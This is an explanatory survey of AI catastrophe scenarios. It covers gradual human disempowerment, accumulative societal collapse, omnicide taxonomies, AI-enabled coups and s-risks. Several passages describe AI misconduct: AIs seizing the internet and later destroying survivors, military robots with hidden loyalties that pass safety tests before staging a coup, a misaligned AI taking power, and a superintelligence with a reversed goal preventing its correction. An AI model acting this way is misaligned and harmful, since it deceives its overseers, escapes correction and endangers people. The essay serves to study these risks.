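The clerk and the paralegal do well for the first few years. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while people are needed for tasks that machines can't do, then collapse before all of those tasks are automated. The clerk gets a raise, loses her job, retrains and loses the next one. The paralegal stays employed a little longer. By the end of the decade, they both live on a basic income of $30,000.

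The couple may well be better off than before. Duvenaud expects the early period to look "really good for the average human", with better services and much cheaper goods, and he thinks it could last a long time. If everything except rent, food and energy costs a tenth of what it used to, they can buy everything they bought before and have $6,000 left.

| Period | Income | Rent, food and energy | Everything else | Left over |
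|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both employed | $60,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Cheap goods, basic income | $30,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Land and energy scarce | $30,000 | $60,000 | $4,000 | –$34,000 |

Their political position has changed more than their standard of living. They still vote, and every party promises to protect human jobs, but a government that slowed automation would fall behind its rivals. They can't strike, because nobody employs them. They can get richer only by persuading the government to pay people like them more, so Duvenaud expects many citizens to become full-time activists. A government under this daily pressure has a reason to limit what they can do. It might also limit how many children they have, since each child would receive the payment and nobody would expect the child to earn a living.

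Hardship begins when the machine economy grows enough to run short of something people also need, such as land or power. If the couple's payment stays the same while rent, food and energy prices rise by 5 percent a year, it stops covering their costs after a little more than five years, and those prices triple after about 23. At 1 percent a year, the payment would cover their costs for about 26 years. They would first notice a higher rent or a smaller flat, and they might cut back for years before they went hungry. Meanwhile, films, medical advice and conversation might cost them almost nothing.

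Owning a home would help people only as long as they could keep it. Duvenaud imagines a family living happily on an acre of land until others come to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same space and energy could run millions of virtual beings. He compares this to property taxes, which already push some older people out of houses bigger than they need.

### Comfort, poverty or death

The couple would stay comfortable only if their income kept up with the price of necessities and someone enforced their right to it. The money could come from shares, taxes on AI or a law that set aside land for people. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, thought some agreement of this kind was likely, because the Earth is tiny compared with the resources in space. Duvenaud asked who the other party to the agreement would be. He said a single city government might protect the monkeys in a nearby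 forest, but if the city grows one house at a time, each new neighbour has a reason to take a little more of the forest. He thinks people need to reach a worldwide agreement while they still have enough influence to shape it.

A comfortable household might also be able to get its influence back. Sienicki and Sienicki count people as permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way of recovering what they lost. If the couple could still vote out a government and change how the AI systems worked, they would be dependent but not yet permanently disempowered.

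The couple would become poor if the payments continued but didn't keep up with prices, or if they lost their savings. A worker who loses everything today can usually earn some of it back. In the forum discussion *Also very rough response*, a defender of the paper compares a future household to a pensioner, who may starve if the pension disappears.

The couple would die if they could neither buy food nor grow it, and nobody gave them any. For humanity to go extinct, this would have to happen to everyone, including landowners, shareholders and farmers in remote places. Economic failure alone seems unlikely to kill everyone, because people with no income can still grow food if they have land and water. Somebody would have to take the land, or industry would have to make it unusable. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep a small income forever. He thinks the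 most likely course is a gradual loss of influence followed by something faster, such as a coup once machines make up much of the army. The couple's last years might then look more like one of the sudden scenarios than like a slow famine.

He also suggests a way to make the distant future less abstract. People often tell him they don't mind who runs the Earth in a thousand years. He felt the same way until he thought of his children and their descendants and asked on which day they would be killed, starved, replaced or uploaded.

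### Having nothing that anyone needs

Even a couple with plenty of money would have to get used to being unnecessary. One essayist sorts AI doom into seven layers and makes the loss of being needed the outermost. He imagines machines satisfying every human desire better than another person could, including the desire for company. The AI might be kind and generous, but people would still know they were inferior at everything, and their friends might prefer to spend time with the machine. He finds a solution of sorts in a novella in which a superintelligence invents a circle of friends for each person, so that nobody has to compare themselves with it all day.

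His next layer is disappointment, which only people who had hoped for more would feel. Some expect AI to cure ageing and make everybody rich. If they got a subsistence income and an ordinary lifespan instead, they might still live no worse than many people do now.

AI might also make some people less lonely. Most of us can't get unlimited affection and patience from other people, as Kulveit and his co-authors note, but an AI can easily be made to supply both. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, describes an experiment with children and robots. The robots couldn't speak, but they offered warmth and touch. Within days the children had bonded strongly with them and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. The experiment shows that a machine can comfort a child for a short time, but not what it would be like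 to grow up in a world where nobody needed you. Jedlička says there is no conclusive evidence yet on whether AI companions replace human relationships in the long run.

### What happened to the horses

The essayist considers a slow fall in the human population more likely than his other layers, and compares it to the decline of horses in the United States. By his figures, the country had about 26.5 million horses around 1920 and 6.7 million in 2023, a quarter as many. He calls this bad news for existing horses but a long way from extinction. The same fall would take the American population from 340 million to about 85 million, roughly what it was in 1906.

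The 1920 total in his figures probably includes mules. The figures also leave out the low point of around 3 million horses in about 1960, before riding for pleasure brought the number back up. Soares pointed out that horses are still around because some people like them. The recovery therefore gives people little comfort unless whoever controls the resources also likes having people around.

Horse numbers also don't record how the horses lived or died. Some went to slaughter, and many were never replaced because their owners stopped breeding them. Before that, many were lost to war, and the essayist cites an estimate that the First World War used about 1,325,000 American horses and mules. He fears that people could likewise die in long wars while machines take over their work. Governments would then invest in machines rather than people, and no one would treat the falling birth rate as an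 emergency.

A human population could shrink just as much without anyone dying early. A stable population needs about 2.1 children per woman. If women had 1.4 on average, close to the rate the essayist gives for Russia, each generation would be two-thirds the size of the one before:

1.4 / 2.1 ≈ 0.67.

With thirty years between generations, annual births would fall by about three quarters in a century. People would see schools close and towns empty, and more of them would grow old without children or grandchildren. Some would mourn the families they had wanted, while others would have chosen not to have children. A three-quarters fall caused by war or hunger would feel entirely different, although the population figures might be the same.

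People also start from a much stronger position than horses did. They can, at least for now, own shares, vote and agree to ban a technology, and they can also see what is coming. The comparison shows that a population can survive losing its economic value, but not whether humans would lose theirs or how they would be treated afterwards.

### Who would own the machines

Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help a small group stage a coup, doubts the economic part of the argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people will stop earning wages but argues that humans will still own the companies, buildings and computers. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If AIs do earn money, governments can tax more than half of it and give the revenue to people. AIs that served their owners well could also invest for them, so people wouldn't need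 to understand the economy to keep their share of it.

Davidson expects a small number of people to end up with nearly everything. He guesses that if developers can make AI do what people want, a future in which all humans lose power is about ten times less likely than one with either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The couple in the rented house might not notice the difference. They would have no more influence under a few human owners than under a machine economy, and their comfort would depend on how generous the owners were.

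Kulveit replied that people in Britain and America think of property rights as secure, but that those rights, like taxes on AI, depend on the state to enforce them. He added that Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, although the king no longer has much say in how it is spent. People could likewise own an economy on paper without controlling it. Another defender of the paper noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies, even with an AI to advise them. A reader answered that the same rules would keep most AIs out too, so the rules didn't explain why AIs would get ahead of people.

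Davidson suggests that governments could give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the interest. At a 4 percent return, the couple would need $600,000 to cover their $24,000 of expenses in the cheap years. An economy growing as fast as the one in the paper's scenario could probably afford that, and people wouldn't have to ask the government for money every year. But the plan would fail if a later government took the money, or if rents rose faster than the return.

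He also argues for waiting, because a slow process gives people time to study it, they could use AI to help, and everyone would have a reason to act if they were all about to lose everything. Making the best case for the other side, he can imagine people living comfortably while they waste humanity's future, but he finds it harder to believe that they would let themselves die. He thinks this might take decades of cultural change, in which people came to welcome AI as humanity's successor or refused to hear that they were in danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests taxes on AI, limits on its use and faster forms of democracy, but says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic commentary, is more pessimistic and calls all the known options horrible.

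### Whether people would accept it

Jedlička mainly objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In Kulveit et al.'s paper, each change encourages the next, and hardly anyone or anything resists. Jedlička thinks history makes such a smooth decline unlikely. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the people now at risk from AI are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike for limits on the use of AI.

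He expects people to split into camps. Those whose living depends on AI would defend it, and some who had lost their work or independence to it would form a resistance. The split could come before superintelligence does, because people who believe it is coming may act as if it were already here. He calls this split a "social singularity" and thinks it could slow, redirect or stop AI. The effects would also vary by country. The European Union, with its stronger job protection and social security, might cushion the loss of work better than the United States.

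This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be peaceful, but a weaker reason to think that people would prevent it. Jedlička himself says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and his co-authors argued that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. Jedlička thinks they give conflict too little attention, but he doesn't show that such a state would lose.

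The dispute over British kings raises the same problem. Duvenaud uses the monarchy to show how someone who owns everything on paper can end up as a figurehead. A commenter replied that the process was not quiet, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their powers partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. If people lose power to AI in the same way, some countries might fall violently and the rest give in. That would be closer to an ordinary takeover, and much more frightening to live through than the slow decline the paper describes.

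Jedlička allows that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before a revolt broke out with little warning. In that case, the couple might have many comfortable years on their basic income before the fighting started. If they joined the revolt, they could face an army with no human soldiers left to refuse orders.

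## Prolonged turbulence: attacks, wars and repression that build up

In the decline that Kulveit and his co-authors describe, most years could pass quietly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes a rougher decline, in which people put up with hacking, propaganda, unemployment and surveillance for years before anything collapses. People cause much of the harm themselves, using AI as a tool, and the scenario doesn't require superintelligence or an AI that seeks power.

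### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes the familiar "decisive" AI catastrophe, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt disaster, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions gradually wear away society's resilience. Eventually a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The trigger can be modest. A blackout that a stable country would recover from in a week might cause the collapse of one whose banks, hospitals and police were already failing.

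Researchers usually treat the harms that could lead to such a collapse as a separate subject from extinction. Hinton, for example, said in 2023 that the ethical problems that worried the AI researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh, however, thinks that fraud, lost jobs and abuses of power can add up to an existential catastrophe if enough of them happen together.

To explain how, she borrows from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance, such as a fault in one AI model, spreads to whatever depends on that model. Other systems build on the faulty results and make the error bigger. Effects can also loop back to where they began. For example, a government that responds to unrest with surveillance may provoke more resistance, then respond with more surveillance. At some point the whole system changes suddenly,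 as a glass shatters under growing pressure.

In an accumulative catastrophe, people would suffer a great deal before the collapse, without being sure that one was coming, whereas the attack in AI 2027 follows the best years anyone has ever had. Kasirzadeh draws the decline as a zigzag with partial recoveries, so people would have some better years and might believe each time that the worst was over. Her diagram has no dates or units, so it could represent a decline of five years or fifty.

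### Life in 2040, before the collapse

Kasirzadeh sets her worked example in 2040 and calls it "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic shocks, and violations of rights. In the scenario, AI assistants help run homes, cities and businesses, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over the internet.

In the future Kasirzadeh describes, propagandists can write for one person at a time and adjust their message to that person's reactions. Someone they have fooled once becomes easier to fool again. Fake video and audio are so common that sensible public debate is nearly impossible, and forged private messages convincingly imitate people the recipient trusts. Kasirzadeh discusses this as a threat to knowledge, but it would also cause everyday worry. A father who got a call for help in his daughter's voice, for example,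 would have to work out whether it was really her.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, criminals use household devices to steal people's identities. They also link hijacked devices into networks that flood power grids and communication systems with traffic, and these attacks get a little more sophisticated each time. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop more infectious and deadlier germs. Kasirzadeh doesn't describe an outbreak, so it isn't clear whether anyone has fallen ill by this stage.

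Democracies and dictatorships now watch their citizens in similar ways. People keep their opinions to themselves because somebody might be listening. Automated profiling singles some people out for scrutiny or unfair treatment, and they often have no way to find out why.

Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new jobs never appeared in large numbers. Governments have tried a basic income, but companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for a decent one. The richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Trade has split between an American and a Chinese bloc with separate technology and currencies, and smaller countries must join one or be left out of both.

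Kasirzadeh expects these harms to reinforce one another. For instance, people who have lost their jobs might be more receptive to propaganda, and a divided public would find it harder to agree on taxes that could help the unemployed. Most people are still alive at this point, and each of their troubles already occurs in some country today. Someone living in 2040 could reasonably see this as a bad period that would pass.

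### The blackout

The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and people protest and riot as services fail. Years of disinformation have taught groups to distrust each other and the authorities, so they can't work together to restore order. Small faults in AI systems now become serious and spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, possibly with AI weapons that no law restrains.

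Kasirzadeh doesn't say who launches the attack, how long the power stays off or how many people die. In a long blackout, the early victims would probably be people who depend on medical equipment, refrigerated medicine or heating. Everyone else would face shortages of clean water and food, and then violence. They would know at once that something terrible had happened, but without working phones or a news source they trusted, many wouldn't know how far it had spread, who was responsible or whether help was coming.

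She doesn't claim that everybody dies either, and billions of people might survive. But at the end of her scenario, recovery is "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse is a real possibility. The survivors' lives would depend on whether they could rebuild.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity survived and recovered. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and daily life everywhere. This is a good argument that a collapse could spread around the world, but not that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. A permanent collapse would need some further cause, such as a war or disease that killed nearly everyone, or a regime that nobody could remove.

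### Who would do the killing

Andrew Critch, whose forecast of a gradual handover ends with extinction by 2050, has also described how several kinds of conflict could kill nearly everyone. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify "omnicides", events that kill all or almost all humans, by who intends to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI. Every possible omnicide fits at least one of these five categories. An attacker who means to kill only some people still counts as intending the omnicide if nearly everyone dies as a result, just as a murderer who also kills bystanders is guilty of murdering them.

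Critch and Tsimerman tell one story for each category.

| Who intends to kill | What happens | How long people take to die |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over work and politics, and machines need the farmland | A few years after farming is abandoned, mostly from hunger |
| States | Drone armies answer each border violation with a larger attack | No figure, but the machines fight on as populations die |
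| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their governments, and one releases deadly germs | Months |
| Individuals | People who want humanity gone practise a worldwide attack in simulations | No figure; conflicts follow the attacks |
| AI | Two AIs seize the internet and win a world war, then later destroy the survivors | No figure; a pleasant period separates the two waves of deaths |

In the story where nobody intends to kill, the catastrophe unfolds slowly. Robots become common in 2027, gain legal rights in more and more countries, and begin to dominate the workforce in 2030. They soon outnumber humans as voters and customers. Then, region by region, solar panels become more profitable than crops. People understand what is happening and protest, but they have no money or votes to back up their demands, and the machines kill those who resort to violence. The loss of human economic value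 that Kulveit and his co-authors fear ends here in famine.

The war between states could be slow too. In this scenario, automation has made countries less dependent on trade, so they have less to lose by fighting. Their leaders program "red lines" into fleets of millions of drones to look tough in negotiations. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones attack automatically, which crosses another line. The leaders could in principle stop the attacks, but this is difficult and makes them look weak. Critch and Tsimerman describe the escalation as rapid, but the war continues while whole nations die out, so it may not be short. Civilians living through it could not surrender to anyone able to stop the drones.

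In the company story, conflict builds up for several years before anyone releases the disease. Employees have become more loyal to their robotics firm than to their country, and fighting breaks out between many such firms and their governments. A desperate company spreads the disease and tries to bargain with its private vaccine, but the negotiations fail. Over the following months, the vaccinated staff would presumably watch most of the world die of a disease their employer had made.

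The individuals who rehearse their attack want it to succeed before anyone can respond, so it would probably be the fastest of the five, even though people openly joke about destroying humanity for years beforehand. The AI story is harder to classify. A large share of humanity dies in a war, and the survivors then live comfortably under AI rule. Many fall in love with the systems that entertain them, and they don't notice when the AIs stop needing them. The AIs eventually use all living things, including people, as fuel and building material.

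All five stories include years of build-up, even those whose final attack might be quick. Kasirzadeh's turbulence would fit most easily with the conflicts started by states or companies, since both begin with failing cooperation and weak governments. Humans intend the killing in three of the five stories, but this isn't evidence about whether people or AIs are more dangerous, because Critch and Tsimerman don't estimate how likely any of the stories is. They also leave out extinction through falling birth rates to concentrate on more abrupt dangers.

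### A dictatorship that might not end

Turbulence could also lead to authoritarian rule. A reader of the economist Bryan Caplan's blog argued that people who have lived with chaos and crime may willingly give up their freedom to escape them, as Germans did before the Nazis took power. If the new government had advanced AI, people might never get their freedom back.

Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008) deals with the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, including those in Russia, Germany and China. These regimes killed over 100 million civilians. Caplan argues that the rulers needed only a small part of this brutality to stay in power. They used the rest to try to change human nature and turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants. Since people don't want to change that much, the rulers had to threaten them, and they made the threats believable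 by carrying them out on a huge scale. The regimes imprisoned or murdered others, such as aristocrats and Jews, because of their birth, so obedience couldn't protect them. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on an effective altruism forum, adds that many more people lived in fear that their lives could be ruined any day.

These regimes were at least fairly short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to let people live more normally after Mao's death. In a post for Econlib (2005), Caplan asked whether this was inevitable or just lucky. A totalitarian system lasts only if each new leader is as committed as the one before. But a regime with freer rivals will fall behind unless it lets its future leaders learn from them, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. Caplan therefore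 feared any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any move towards a world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison.

AI might do both, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. Like Kulveit and his co-authors, Forethought warns that AI could replace the soldiers, officials and workers on whom even dictators now depend. It adds that these systems could all obey a single person. A head of state might openly demand such loyalty, or the head of an AI company might secretly build it in, so that military robots pass their safety tests and later carry out a coup. Afterwards the ruler could replace even close allies. AI systems could go on pursuing the ruler's aims indefinitely, which would solve the succession problem, and a country far ahead in AI might be able to dominate all the others.

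Forethought says much less than Caplan about what life would be like. It mentions surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of opponents, and warns that such concentrated power could lead to atrocities. If Caplan is right about why past regimes used so much terror, a ruler with an AI workforce might need less of it, because there would be little reason to turn people into servants. Most people might then be constantly watched but otherwise left alone. But they would have no protection if the ruler was cruel or stopped providing for them.

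The length of such a regime could matter as much as its cruelty. If the population stayed at eight billion and people lived for 80 years, about 100 billion people would live their whole lives under a thousand-year dictatorship. Because they had never known anything else, they might suffer less from the lack of freedom than the first generation did, but fear, hunger and imprisonment would hurt them just as much.

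Caplan guessed there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge during the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He wrote in another post for Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. His guess long predates today's AI. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk of a truly perpetual regime much lower than 5 percent, but expects that any long-lasting one would cause immense suffering.

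Forethought believes that countermeasures could reduce the risk of AI-enabled coups to very low levels if work on them starts now. It recommends, for example, that independent experts check AI systems for hidden loyalties and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, notes that encryption and the internet help rebels as well as governments. Forethought also considers the possibility that a misaligned AI helps a would-be dictator stage a coup and later seizes power itself.

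Efforts to prevent other catastrophes could make this one more likely. Kasirzadeh recommends international control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, to prevent a decisive catastrophe. Caplan worried that exaggerated fears of doomsday would be used to justify a world government that would prove worse than the danger. Kasirzadeh's proposal falls well short of a world government, and for accumulative risks she prefers many separate bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find.

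### Signs of strain in autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, attackers were already using AI in some of the ways Kasirzadeh describes. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that combined automated tools with cheap or illicitly resold AI models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or fewer than seven a day. Investigators think AI played a part in many of these breaches, though not necessarily all. On December 5, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at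 least October.

None of this is evidence of collapse. A count of breaches doesn't measure lasting damage. The British agency found that the attackers were using familiar methods, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and it thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. For most people affected, the harm was probably closer to a stolen password or a cancelled appointment than to Kasirzadeh's blackout.

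Infrastructure is a greater concern because failures there can spread. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), describes how AI is becoming essential to American power grids, transport and communications. It compares this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to attacks they still struggle to stop. A failure in the AI that controls a water utility may cut off the water supply, whereas one at a bank may only trigger an unnecessary fraud alert. AI also needs electricity, water and telecommunications, so a blackout could disable the AI systems that operators rely on to restore power.

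### Whether societies would recover in time

*Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes Kasirzadeh's scenario, like Kulveit's, for describing only feedback that makes things worse. People who see their society failing may change their habits, laws or government, and so might not let the damage pile up. But their expectations can also do harm. Customers who wrongly believe that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, a public that expected collapse might help cause it by hoarding food or refusing to cooperate.

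Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a more general reason for hope. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and Narayanan developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that compared AI with electricity and the internet. If they are right, automation might take much longer than fifteen years to eliminate 40 percent of existing jobs, and workers would have more time to adjust.

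They also see existing institutions as an important source of stability, although they think those institutions need serious reform. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Because they expect powerful models to remain widely available, they think society has to be able to withstand attacks and repair the damage, and can't rely on keeping AI away from attackers or on making the models well behaved.

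Slow change may not favour defenders, though. A hospital has to test new software, train staff and find the money before it can improve its security, while a criminal can try a new AI model the day it appears. Kapoor and his co-authors also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. Breaking into a computer is easy to check, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't, while rebuilding public trust is very open-ended.

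The disagreement depends largely on whether societies recover from each shock before the next one arrives, which a simple calculation can illustrate. Suppose that each shock destroys 10 points of a society's capacity, starting from 100, and that the society regains 8 points in the six months before the next. It loses 2 points each time, so after *n* shocks its capacity is

C = 100 − n × (10 − 8) = 100 − 2n.

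The society would take twenty shocks, or ten years, to fall to 60. If the shocks came every three months, it would regain only 4 points after each and would fall below 60 in 21 months. If it could regain all 10 points between shocks, it would not decline, however many it suffered. The numbers are invented, but they show that a modest rise in the frequency of attacks could matter a great deal to a society that was only just recovering between them.

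Researchers could measure some of this by recording how long hospitals and utilities take to restore services after an attack, and whether a second attack of the same kind does less harm. They could also check whether enough trained people remain to run a power grid or a water system by hand. Pendleton and colleagues worry about this because they expect AI to displace workers who could otherwise step in when something goes wrong. They think there is only a limited time to build in safeguards before doing so becomes too difficult and expensive. Kasirzadeh accepts that nobody yet knows which warning signs would show that a society was close to the point of no return.

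Average recovery times could still be misleading. A country might handle a hundred separate attacks well but fail when one fault disables every service that uses the same AI provider. Pendleton and colleagues note that a handful of companies already dominate AI and cloud computing, and that several large cloud outages have shown the danger. The trigger in Kasirzadeh's scenario is an attack of this kind, which hits three continents at once and leaves few places able to send help.

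The evidence from autumn 2026 fits the resilience view better, because ordinary precautions would have stopped most of the attacks. But it is little guide to 2040, when people may depend on AI for far more. Even if a country recovered fully from every shock, some of its people could lose their savings, miss medical treatment or be killed, and many others could spend years waiting for the next attack.

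## Fates worse than death: the arguments about s-risks

In every scenario described so far, death ends each person's suffering. Someone born under a thousand-year dictatorship would endure it for one lifetime at most. Researchers who study s-risks worry about futures in which the victims can't die, or in which they vastly outnumber everyone who has ever lived. Much of this research comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small group formerly called the Foundational Research Institute.

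### A grade worse than extinction

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", and DiGiovanni uses the same wording in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*. "Significant" here means large compared with the suffering we should expect in the future anyway. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) instead require an s-risk to threaten severe suffering in astronomical amounts, far more than all the suffering in Earth's history.

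A civilization spread across space could contain more suffering than all of human history even if most of its members lived well. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that one star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a trillion of those minds lived in misery, that would be 10^13 miserable minds, about 85 times the roughly 117 billion people ever born. An s-risk isn't always an existential risk, because the rest of that civilization might be everything humanity had hoped for.

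The worst grade in Bostrom's original scheme, "terminal", covers both the annihilation of a people and its permanent enslavement. Sotala and Gloor add a third grade, "hellish", for outcomes worse than death.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death | Prolonged torture, then death |
| Global | A thinner ozone layer | Extinction | A worldwide hell |

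Bostrom put the word "hellish" on a 2013 version of his chart but listed no outcomes under it. To show that such outcomes exist, Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients. Most of them rated being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The patients were judging these conditions in advance, and people sometimes cope better than they expect to. But some people in such conditions choose euthanasia where it is legal, which is stronger evidence.

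The extra grade changes some practical advice. Bostrom had rejected the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. He argued that, since we can never rule out extinction, the rule would imply that we should all start partying. Sotala and Gloor reply that hellish outcomes are worse than extinction, so the rule would imply that we should prevent them.

How bad an s-risk is also depends on whether happy lives can make up for miserable ones. Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, might accept a huge number of miserable lives if an even larger number of happy ones could not exist without them. They would object to a future in which misery outweighed happiness over the whole of history. People who think nothing can compensate for torture would object to a future with far less misery than that.

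### Suffering as a by-product

An AI could cause enormous suffering as a side effect of pursuing other goals. DiGiovanni compares this to factory farming, which kills about 70 billion land animals a year because it is a cheap way to produce meat. A superintelligence with projects across the galaxy would need workers, such as robots, planning programs and virtual scientists. Pain seems to have evolved because it steers animals away from harm, and Sotala and Gloor think it might be the simplest way to do this. An AI whose goals gave no weight to suffering might then build workers that felt pain. Writers on s-risks call these workers "suffering subroutines", meaning parts of a larger system that can themselves suffer.

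Such workers might feel pain and very little joy. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who argues that negative emotions trigger particular responses, such as running away in fear, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. An AI designing obedient specialists might have a use for fear but not for play. This argument applies a theory about human emotions to machines that nobody has built, so it shows at most that we can't count on good feelings to balance the bad.

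Competition could have the same effect even with no single AI in charge. Bostrom imagines an economy of uploads that work all the time, and warns that anxious workers might be more productive than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects uploads to be mostly happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that his forecast depends on happiness and productivity going together, which isn't guaranteed.

Some writers also give reasons to expect less suffering. Ben West, whom Sotala and Gloor discuss, says people are usually "not evil, just lazy" and will give up a cruel method once a kinder one is cheaper, as could happen if meat grown from cells undercut farming. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, adds that an AI's factories might be very dull. Once the AI had built them, simple machines could repeat the same steps with few accidents, no hunger and no conflict,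 and only a few intelligent supervisors would need to handle anything unexpected.

The victims here would be digital minds and robots. A person alive today would be among them only if an AI scanned their brain and put the upload to work.

### Simulated minds

A superintelligence might simulate people to predict how they would behave. Bostrom calls it "mind crime" if the simulated people are conscious and the AI puts them through painful situations and then deletes them. An AI might also simulate the evolution of life to estimate how often intelligent aliens arise. If the simulated animals were conscious, they would suffer from hunger, disease and predators as real animals do.

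DiGiovanni gives two reasons why an AI might not remove the suffering from its simulations. Editing out the pain would make a simulation less faithful, and therefore less accurate as a forecast. It would also take some effort, which an indifferent AI has no reason to make.

Tomasik doubts that an AI could simulate a whole planet exactly on a computer smaller than the planet. It would have to model most of the world roughly and save the detail for what mattered. Since living things would matter most to a study of evolution, the AI might simplify the rocks and oceans but model the animals in detail. Nobody knows how much detail a simulated animal needs before it can feel anything.

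A simulated person might be unable to tell that they were in a simulation, and might take their misfortunes for ordinary bad luck. Most simulated people would never have lived outside the simulation. But an AI that had kept scans of real people, as the one in AI 2027 does after killing them, could use the scans to simulate those people too.

### An AI whose values are almost right

An AI that cares about people has more reason to fill the universe with them than one that cares only about, say, mathematics, and it could get something badly wrong. DiGiovanni calls this a "near miss". In Tomasik's example, developers ask an AI to create huge numbers of simulated human lives. By its own standards the AI does what they asked, but it skimps on detail to save computing power, and the people it creates are mentally ill or can't cope with their alien surroundings.

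An AI might also put our values in the wrong order. Sotala and Gloor note that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from historical records could rank propriety or punishment above preventing pain, and enforce that ranking everywhere.

A small mistake can reverse an AI's goal. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could. DiGiovanni cites this as a harmless example of a near miss. The researchers could correct their model, but a superintelligence with a reversed goal might prevent anyone from correcting it. Most reversed goals would be harmless. For example, an AI with the goal of reducing the number of paperclips would not aim to hurt anybody. Reversal is dangerous when the original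 goal contains a detailed account of what people want.

Yudkowsky has therefore proposed never giving an AI a complete account of human values. Without a description of what we would find worse than death, the AI couldn't pursue it if its goal were reversed. Sotala and Gloor also suggest a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main one fails a safety check. People would have to agree on the check and make sure it worked at the right moment.

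Tomasik and DiGiovanni write mostly about newly created minds. But an AI that cared about humans in a distorted way would also have a reason to keep existing humans alive, so this scenario is more relevant to people alive today than the suffering of an AI's workers. They might live long, healthy lives in a world that the AI had designed for them and wouldn't let them leave.

### Threats between rivals

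An AI that doesn't care about suffering could also extort a rival that does by threatening to create vast numbers of miserable minds. The threat would be pointless against an AI that didn't care, so Sotala and Gloor warn against making the reduction of suffering an AI's fallback goal.

Carrying out such a threat would leave both sides worse off than a deal, so two rational AIs would have good reason to settle. Human wars are also worse for both sides than a deal, but they still happen. Political scientists attribute many wars to each side hiding its strength or not trusting the other to keep a promise. DiGiovanni expects these problems to affect AIs too. An AI might also carry out one threat to make others believe its next one.

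Paul Christiano was sceptical of most s-risk scenarios when he discussed them on LessWrong. Conflict was the only named cause that made sense to him as a reason to create suffering deliberately and with maximum efficiency, but he allowed for causes nobody had thought of.

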